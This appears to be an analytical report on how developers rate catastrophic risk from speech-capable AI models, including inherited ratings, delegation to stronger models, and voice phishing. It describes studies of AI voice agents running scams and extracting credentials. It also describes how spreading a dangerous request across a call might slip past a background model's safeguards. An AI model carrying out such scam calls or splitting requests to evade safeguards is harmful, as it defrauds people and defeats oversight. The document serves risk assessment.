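Suppose a threshold is 100 on some scale and speech adds at most 10. If the tested model scores 75, the voice model can score at most 85, which is below the threshold, so the argument works. If the tested model scores 95, the voice model could reach 105. The closer the tested model is to a threshold, the more precisely a developer needs to know how much speech adds.

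### How much room is left

In 2024, OpenAI inferred the rating of GPT-4o's speech from tests of its writing, except for persuasion. GPT-4o scored so low on the hacking tests that it would have remained a poor hacker even if speech had made it noticeably more capable. OpenAI gave it 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also scored 0% across 100 trials of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and acquire resources.

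Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below the critical level and calls the gap a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the critical level. The same buffer applies to a voice model released between rounds.

By August 2026 the tested models had crossed some of those alert thresholds. The table combines the February results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026).

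| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Below the alert threshold | Past the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| Cybersecurity | Past the alert threshold, below the critical level | Past the alert threshold, below the critical level |
| Harmful manipulation | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
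| AI research | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment | Below the alert threshold | Below the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came fairly close to the critical level in the weapons testing. Some of the experts who tested it obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google placed the model below that level because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details.

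That judgement may well be right, but it makes an inherited rating harder to justify. Google tested Gemini 3.7 Flash thoroughly and could judge how much steering it needed. When a voice model inherits the result, Google has to assume that the new model wouldn't need less steering. That assumption is easy to accept for the August models, since one translates speech and the other two transcribe it. It would be harder to accept for a model that can talk someone through a problem.

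### A weaker model can be stronger at one thing

A model's general ability is an imperfect guide to its ability in a single category, as one of Google's own results shows. Google based the Flash Live rating on Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think because that was its most generally capable model. But in cybersecurity, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for computing costs, and showed no sign of greater capability even with a lot of computing. Google had tested both modes, so the cyber rating was sound, but if it had tested only Deep Think, it would have missed the mode that performed better in cybersecurity.

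Manipulation, too, can stay the same when general ability improves. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Gemini 3 Pro on a range of benchmarks, but the largest effect each model had on people's beliefs was the same. So a model with slightly less general ability isn't necessarily less manipulative.

Even benchmarks made for audio can rank the same models differently. Google DeepMind published results for two OpenAI voice models, GPT-Realtime and the newer GPT-Realtime 1.5, on two tests that outside companies ran. The newer model scored much higher on following instructions through a long conversation (34.7% to 20.4%) but slightly lower on reasoning about recordings (81.1% to 83.3%). Which model is "less capable" therefore depends on the test, and neither test covers weapons.

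A developer can also widen such differences deliberately. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 from its general model, GPT-5.5, to be better at biology, with comparable abilities in other areas. OpenAI ran biological tests on the specialised model instead of relying on GPT-5.5's results. Voice models are specialised for conversation, so the equivalent precaution would be to test them directly for manipulation.

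OpenAI has a sensible rule for deciding when one model's results can stand in for another's. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), it generally treats results for GPT-5.5 as strong evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing for each answer. It tests Pro separately where it thinks the extra computing could materially affect the risk. On one set of questions about hands-on biology, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro scored just above it, at 81.67%. Adding speech changes a model more than extra computing does, at least in risk categories that involve people.

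### What speech adds

Developers' best reply is that speech adds nothing to the knowledge someone needs for a weapon. Any spoken instruction can also be written down, and a model that doesn't know how to make a pathogen can't explain it aloud. Speech is also often a worse format than text. One of OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-5.5 starts from DNA sequences 3,000 letters long. Reading one aloud at three letters a second would take about 17 minutes, and a listener would probably make mistakes writing it down.

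This reply is strong for facts and computer code, where δ_k is probably close to zero and a tested text model gives a good upper limit for a weaker voice model. It is less complete for practical skill. Developers test biological troubleshooting with written questions that already describe the problem. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live accepts live video and answers at once, so it might detect a mistake that a beginner wouldn't know to mention. A written test can't measure that ability, though nobody has shown that it gives meaningful help with a weapon, and a model with poor knowledge would still give poor advice.

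The reply doesn't apply to manipulation, where the danger comes from the effect on a listener, which depends only partly on knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash can listen to audio but produce only text, so when Google infers that Flash Live is below the manipulation threshold, it is using models that can't speak to put an upper limit on the risk from one that can. The inference could still be correct, because the persuasion research gives some reason to think facts matter more than delivery. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that its testing environments may not draw out everything a model can do, even without considering speech.

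Manipulation also has a larger margin before the alert threshold than weapons or cybersecurity, because both tested models were below it. But the threshold is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether adding speech could raise a model to it.

Google could run some direct tests on Flash Live with little effort. The model accepts text and can return text, so Google could give it the same written questions about weapons that it gives a text model. It could also convert a test into speech, as Google DeepMind did with a travel-booking benchmark to show how well Flash Live uses other software. Expert red teaming and human studies take much more effort, but a short set of questions in each risk category would at least check whether the voice model is weaker than the text model in that category.

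### When the stronger model is over the threshold

If the stronger model is itself over the catastrophic-risk threshold, showing that the voice model is weaker doesn't establish that it is under the threshold, because it could be weaker and still be over.

OpenAI ran no self-improvement tests on its July 2026 GPT-Live models, GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini, because they were less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on "several intelligence evaluations", which it didn't name. Skipping these tests was reasonable, since GPT-5.5 had no plausible chance of reaching High in self-improvement and speech is unlikely to make a model a better AI researcher. But OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in the other two Tracked Categories.

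| Tracked Category | GPT-5.5 and the High threshold | What follows if GPT-Live is weaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI self-improvement | C(GPT-5.5) < T | C(GPT-Live) < T |
| Biological and chemical | Treated as C(GPT-5.5) ≥ T | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity | Treated as C(GPT-5.5) ≥ T | Nothing |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither GPT-Live model could plausibly be High in any category "when operating without delegation". OpenAI published no biological or cyber scores for GPT-Live to support this conclusion.

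The conclusion is plausible for cybersecurity, because GPT-Live can't run code. For biology it would help to see the scores, because OpenAI now rates some of its fast, light models High. It first treated an "Instant" model as High in both biology and cybersecurity two months before the GPT-Live card, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The day after the GPT-Live card, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave the same rating to Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in a new family. GPT-Live may be much weaker than either model, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

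### What delegation changes

Most of the catastrophic risk in the GPT-Live product comes from the models that its voice model delegates to. When the voice model delegates to GPT-5.5, the user gets roughly the ability of GPT-5.5, minus whatever is lost in the handoff. A product that includes a model with High capability also has High capability, regardless of which model speaks to the user.

OpenAI says the stronger model's safeguards still apply when GPT-Live delegates work to it. GPT-5.5 should refuse a dangerous biological question whether it is typed or comes through GPT-Live. OpenAI can also end harmful calls, and if someone repeatedly abuses the service, it can make the service worse for them or take action against their account.

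The safety claim then depends on safeguards rather than on the model's limited capabilities. OpenAI had anticipated this change for its models in general. It wrote in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that their limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it would soon need safeguards it could rely on. OpenAI uses both arguments for GPT-Live, citing limited capabilities for the voice model and safeguards for the model behind it.

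A claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs different evidence from a claim that its safeguards work. A developer supports a claim of weakness by trying hard to get dangerous work out of the model and failing. To support a claim about safeguards, it has to attack them, and one attack that works reliably can disprove the claim. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found that pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 consistently recognised high-risk requests and avoided detailed practical help. But it didn't systematically test how easily a determined user could get round this, and remained unsure. OpenAI has invited selected researchers to look for a single method that defeats the biological safeguards.

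Delegation could make those safeguards either stronger or weaker. The background model receives text, so a noisy recording or a strange tone of voice can't confuse it directly. But it depends on what the voice layer sends it. If a user spreads a dangerous request over twenty minutes of conversation and the background model receives only a few harmless-looking fragments, it may answer questions it would have refused with the full conversation. OpenAI's monitors on the call could catch this, but OpenAI hasn't published a test of how often they do.

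OpenAI ran its everyday safety evaluations on GPT-Live with delegation, to match how people would use the product, but assessed catastrophic risk without it. There is a case for assessing the two models separately, since GPT-5.5 already had its own rating and safeguards. But a High rating for the combined product would have required OpenAI to decide whether those safeguards work well enough during a phone call, which is a more useful question than whether the voice model is dangerous alone.

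### When the background model changes

The combination can also change after the rating. Outside developers can now replace GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, which is at the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Both products could use the same voice model, with the same rating "without delegation", but the model behind the voice would be far more capable in the product with GPT-6 Astra.

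According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company applies extra automated checks when developers use models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, and it may temporarily limit access if it sees suspicious activity. Those checks should also apply when the request comes through GPT-Live. OpenAI also allows background models from other companies, but its checks can't cover them, so the safeguards are whatever the other company provides. The added danger is probably small for biology, since anyone with access to an unsafe model could type their questions into it.

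The same reasoning would apply to other developers. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta couldn't rule out that its model reached the "high risk" threshold in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological risk before mitigations. Meta released the model because it judged that several layers of safeguards reduced the risk enough. If Meta put a voice model in front of Muse Spark 1.1, the voice model's weakness wouldn't by itself show that the product was safe.

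GPT-Live-1.1 reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and outside developers in November, according to the Chinese news report *GPT-Live-1.1语音模型向开发者开放* (凤凰网科技, 2026). It is better at recognising letters and numbers, and developers can again choose the background model. It has its own system card, listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, so the July determination covers only the two original models.

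New tools can undermine a rating even if both models stay the same. OpenAI acknowledged this for cybersecurity when it described the risk from GPT-Live itself as "highly constrained at launch" because the voice models had no broad access to tools of their own. It promised to reassess its safeguards before enabling more. OpenAI didn't mention a new assessment in its September announcement for developers, and it may not have needed one under that promise, because the tools still belong to the background model. But the announcement includes sample code that connects GPT-Live-1 to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sample restricts Codex to reading files, but developers can change that setting, and if they let Codex run programs, their voice product can run them too.

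## When a voice is one step in a severe attack

A voice model that can't run code could still play a part in a severe cyberattack, because criminals often get into a company's computers by phoning one of its employees. The damage then depends on what that employee's account can reach. A caller who gets a password may be able to shut down a business for weeks, which can do much more harm than a single fraudulent payment. If a speech-capable model ever contributes to a catastrophe, it will probably be as one step in an attack like this, where most of the harm comes after the call.

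### Calls that opened company networks

Voice phishing means persuading someone over the phone to hand over a password, a security code or access to a system. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in this way in 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Only exploiting software flaws was more common, at 32%. In attacks on cloud services, voice phishing was the most common way in, at 23%, which SecurityWeek attributes largely to two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider.

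Email phishing fell from 14% of intrusions to 6% in a year. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) notes that automated controls are much worse at stopping attacks in which a person responds live. A company can scan every email before an employee opens it, but it usually learns about a suspicious phone call only if the employee reports it.

In 2026 a hacker stole the personal information of more than six million people from Odido, a telecoms company in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million inhabitants. The hacker phoned a customer support agent and captured the agent's login details with a fake web page. The voice on the call was human, and Dutch police later released a reconstruction with the hacker's real voice and asked the public to identify it (Whittaker, *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, 2026).

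The cost of the attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) is better documented. Archie Norman, M&S's chairman, described the attack to MPs in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The attackers got in on 17 April 2025 through what Norman called "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person and supplying that person's details. M&S noticed them two days later and shut down many of its systems to contain the damage. It estimated lost profit at £300 million before insurance, or roughly $400 million.

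Norman said that the break-in partly involved another company, but didn't mention a phone call or an artificial voice. King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* adds that the attackers apparently got a contractor's support desk to reset an administrator's password. People often make such requests by phone, but this doesn't prove that the attackers did. The M&S attack is therefore better evidence of the damage impersonation can do than of what a voice can do.

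The M&S loss was about 16 times the Arup theft, in which criminals faked a whole video meeting. The difference comes from the targets, since a finance employee can send away only so much money, whereas M&S sold a third of its clothing and home goods online and lost around £10 million in profit each week its website couldn't take orders. Even so, it would take about 500 losses of this size to reach the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. California's $1 billion threshold is only two and a half times the M&S loss, though it's unclear whether lost profit would count as a loss of property under that law.

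An attack on a payment network, or on a supplier that thousands of companies depend on, could cost far more. But Norman also told MPs that because banks must keep running, they have several layers of backup systems that a retailer could not justify paying for. Targets where one phone call could lead to a catastrophe tend to be better prepared for such an attack than M&S was.

### How often the caller is artificial

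Surveys and threat reports suggest that some callers already use AI. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of corporate security chiefs said that AI deepfakes had been used against their organisation in the past year, according to Kobie's *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (2026). This figure relies on the security chiefs' own impressions and could include failed attacks. The listening experiments on cloned voices also showed that people are poor judges of whether a voice is real.

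*ShinyHunters Calling* (Büyükkaya, 2025), a report for the security company EclecticIQ, gives conflicting accounts of how ShinyHunters makes its calls. It reports that members of the group used commercial AI voice agents to automate calls and adapt them to each victim's answers, but also that the group's leader claimed members of Scattered Spider make all of its calls. The leader may have been boasting about the group's connections, or the AI agents may have made only a small share of the calls.

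*How AI is enabling voice-based hacking attacks to become riskier* (Randall, August 2026) describes voice-based campaigns against some of the largest American hedge funds and banks, so voice attacks on important financial companies are a current problem, whether a person or an AI is speaking. Kutscher doesn't regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Kutscher's account is the most useful evidence of the group because Mandiant investigates what happened after a break-in instead of asking companies what they think happened.

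### Impersonating people in power

Criminals and foreign agents can also use a copied voice to exploit an official's authority. Avatier's *Deepfake voice* recounts a May 2025 FBI warning that people were impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages. The senders tried to build rapport with their targets and then get into their personal accounts. Someone also sent fake messages that year impersonating Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State.

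A severe attack using an impersonated voice would succeed only if the message reached someone with the power to do great damage, and that person believed it, acted before anyone checked, and did something that others couldn't reverse. If each of these four conditions had a 1 in 10 chance of being met, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. The real chances are unknown, and repeated attempts would make officials more suspicious.

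The strongest safeguards apply to the most dangerous decisions. A US president must confirm their identity with codes to order a nuclear strike, so a perfect copy of the president's voice would not be enough. Diplomats can call back on a known number, and they usually have staff who would expect to hear about an important conversation. These checks are weakest in a fast-moving crisis and on private phones, which is presumably why the impostors targeted personal accounts. A message from an official's real account is also harder to doubt than one from an unknown number.

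A human hoaxer may have come closer to causing a severe outcome than any cloned voice has. During the Mumbai attacks in November 2008, someone posing as India's foreign minister reportedly threatened Pakistan's president by phone, and Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The caller didn't need a copied voice, because the crisis made the threat believable. Cloning would help most when the listener knows the real speaker well, but such a listener can also most easily call the speaker back to check.

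A war started by a faked phone call is the one voice risk for which it is easy to imagine thousands of deaths, the other half of OpenAI's threshold. The risk still fits the company's criteria poorly, because a developer can measure how convincing a copied voice is but can infer very little from that about whether a government would go to war over a call.

### Software that makes the whole call

Both kinds of attack currently need a person to do the talking. A voice agent, meaning a speech-capable model with instructions and access to other software, could in principle do this instead. Researchers showed in 2024 that the components already existed.

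In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected GPT-4o's voice interface to a web browser and had it attempt five scams, five times each. The agent succeeded in 36% of all runs, at an average cost of less than $0.75 per success. One of the hardest scams was to get a customer's bank login and security code over the phone and then transfer money out of the account. The agent succeeded at this once in five attempts. The scam took 26 actions on the bank's website and about three minutes.

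With only 25 runs, the true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% to 55%. More importantly, a researcher played a deliberately gullible victim, so the experiment tested whether the agent could carry out a scam, not whether it could persuade anyone. For many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing details such as a password, which better speech recognition would make less common.

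In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI system could persuade people to reveal sensitive information by phone. They built ViKing, a cascaded system like ChatGPT's first voice feature, and had it call 240 paid participants playing employees of an invented company. The participants had been given both sensitive and harmless information, and ViKing got sensitive information from 52% of them. The figure was 77% among participants who had received no warning about such calls and 33% among those who had received the strongest warning.

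Of these studies, this one most closely resembles an attack on a company, and the effect of the warnings is encouraging. The 52% is probably too high for a real workplace, because revealing an imaginary company's secrets doesn't put anyone's job at risk. Figueiredo and colleagues warn against applying their rates directly to the real world.

The cost per successful call ranged from $0.50 to $1.16, depending on how much the participants knew about the risk. If the lower figure is for the group with no warning and the higher one is for the group with the strongest warning, the cost per attempt was about $0.38 in both groups (0.77 × $0.50 and 0.33 × $1.16).

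Also in 2024, an AI system competed against experienced human callers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, with 22 minutes for each side. The AI system achieved 17 objectives and the human team 12, according to KnowBe4's *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*. The author built the AI system. A single contest can't establish which side is generally better, but the result suggests that the AI could keep up with experienced callers.

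In the largest recent study, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Verdun and colleagues randomly assigned 4,100 American adults to 37 conditions. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript. The scam calls followed five stories, from a fake card company to a sister in distress, and six voice products supplied the AI voices. Across the AI scam calls, 16.5% of people said they would comply or were unsure. The rate was highest, at 36.1%, for a cloned voice of the sister.

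Counting unsure answers inflates these rates, since many unsure people would not pay. On the other hand, a recording, unlike a live caller, can't respond when a listener hesitates. All five stories were aimed at consumers, so the study doesn't measure how trained help desk staff would react.

The researchers' summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, reports that how persuasive people found the caller predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. This held whether or not people thought they were listening to an AI. If the finding carries over to real calls, labelling a voice as artificial would protect fewer people than one might hope.

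| Study | What the AI had to do | Who was listening | Result | Cost or profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024 | Complete a scam, including the steps on a website | A researcher playing a credulous victim | 36% of 25 runs succeeded | Under $0.75 per success |
| Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024 | Get confidential information in a live call | 240 people playing employees | 52% disclosed it | $0.50 to $1.16 per success |
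| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | Persuade people through a recording or transcript | 4,100 US adults | 16.5% would or might comply | From a loss to a profit of about $3 an hour, depending on the model |

### The economics of automated calls

Heiding and colleagues conclude that the main risk today is cheap automation rather than a superhuman ability to persuade. They estimate that a human scammer on American wages would lose $27 an hour, while an AI caller would make $1 to $3 an hour with Gemini, Sesame or ElevenLabs and lose money with the other three products.

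The system makes one to three dollars an hour when it runs one call at a time. The researchers put the cost of building it at $16,120, and calculate that the most profitable version would have to call 24 hours a day for 226 days to earn that back. In practice it would take longer, because few people answer the phone in the middle of the night. With 100 calls running at once, the same system would recover its cost in a little over two days, provided that it didn't run out of people to call and phone companies didn't block it.

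AI's cost advantage over human callers is also smaller than it looks, because few scam operations pay American wages and some of the largest use forced labour. Human callers may already be profitable where wages are very low, and automation there would increase the criminals' margin without creating a new business.

### What the frameworks already cover

OpenAI's Research Category for long-range autonomy already includes social engineering as a possible step in a cyberattack. If a model is rated High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI may respond to this risk by requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Because the requirement depends on the Tracked Category rating, a model's ability to talk any help desk into giving it access would not trigger any requirement by itself.

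The cybersecurity category could cover such a model more directly. A model is rated High if it removes certain bottlenecks, and a shortage of skilled callers might count as one. But none of the cyber tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework mentions phone calls, and the examples are mostly about finding software flaws, avoiding detection and running campaigns. The framework's clause on autonomous theft and extortion would cover an AI agent that phoned a help desk, copied a company's data and demanded a ransom without human oversight.

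The published cyber evidence for GPT-4o, GPT-Live and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live doesn't cover phone calls either, because none of it comes from a model that was speaking. A model could therefore do badly on hacking problems and still help someone get into a network by phoning to ask for a password reset. OpenAI acknowledges that better tools and methods can reveal more ability than a single round of tests, and treats its test results as a lower bound on ability. A telephone is such a tool, so there is a good case for giving the model one during the test.

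### Is the human caller the bottleneck?

Some people would argue that a model that can make phone calls gives attackers nothing they don't already have, because human callers already get into large companies, as the hacker did at Odido. On this view, a developer should measure what happens after the call, when the attackers look for valuable data and shut down systems.

The opposing view is that software that makes the calls would remove a limit on the number of attacks, because good human callers are hard to find and each can hold only one conversation at a time. Under OpenAI's criteria, that increase in scale could make the outcome net new.

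A recruitment campaign from February 2026 supports both sides. Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, an alliance of criminal groups, offered women $500 to $1,000 upfront for each call to a company help desk (Miller-Osborn, 2026, *Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters (SLH) Kicks Off Campaign to Recruit Women*). The group supplied the script, so it was paying for a believable voice and quick reactions, which a speech-to-speech model provides. The high pay suggests that suitable callers are scarce. But the group was still hiring people well after AI voice agents became available, which suggests that it didn't consider the agents good enough or didn't trust them with an important target.

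The price of a call matters much less for a large target than for a small one. Büyükkaya reports that ShinyHunters sold stolen airline data for up to $1 million per company. At $1,000 a call, a group would break even on a $1 million sale if only 1 call in 1,000 worked. Software at $0.38 a call would save money, but the crime was already worth attempting. If a victim is worth only $2,000, a human caller has to succeed on 1 call in 2 to break even, while the software has to succeed on about 1 in 5,000. Cheap automation should therefore increase small crimes first, which are everyday harms by any company's definition.

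Persistence could also help attackers at large companies. Norman told MPs that 50,000 people work on M&S's systems and that an attacker has to be lucky only once. If each call had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in n calls would be 1 − 0.999^n, or about 10% for 100 calls and 95% for 3,000. At the recruiters' prices, 3,000 calls would cost $1.5 million to $3 million, compared with a little over $1,100 for software. The calls wouldn't be independent, though, because staff would start warning each other long before an attacker had made 3,000 calls.

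Whether more calls lead to more severe attacks also depends on the later stages. Suppose a group's callers can open 50 networks a month, but its hackers can work through only 10. Doubling the calls would then achieve nothing. Kutscher reports that the median delay between one group gaining access to a network and passing it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This may mean the second group has spare capacity, in which case getting in is the bottleneck. But Mandiant attributes the drop to groups working together directly instead of selling access on underground markets. The figure also isn't specific to phone calls.

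Evidence from the intrusions known so far favors the view that voice is replaceable. People made the Odido call, and Mandiant did not find AI to be the direct cause of the breaches it investigated in 2025. The argument about scale becomes much stronger if a model can also do the hacking, as OpenAI says Astra can with suitable tools and access. A group with enough software for every later stage, but only five good callers, would gain a great deal from a voice model that could hold a thousand conversations at once.

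A direct comparison on real help desks would help to settle this. Companies already hire security testers to attack them with permission, and Mandiant's testers use AI techniques in some of that work. Testers could randomly assign each call to a human professional or a voice model and record how often the help desk did what the caller asked. If people succeeded 20% of the time and the model 10%, about 200 calls in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A success rate close to the human one would weaken the claim that the model's calls add nothing, because a model could make many more calls than a person.

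Such a comparison wouldn't reveal whether calls are the bottleneck. To find out, a developer could run the same attacking agent against a simulated company twice, once with a phone line to a staffed help desk and once without. If the agent took over far more of the network with the phone, its text-only cyber score would be too low. If it got no further with the phone because it couldn't exploit the access it gained, the developer could reasonably leave voice out of the test.

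If voice agents become good substitutes for human callers, the price criminals pay for a help-desk call should fall well below $500, and intrusions should rise faster than the number of people making calls. Investigators could track this shift more easily if companies recorded how many calls came before each break-in and whether the voice was synthetic.
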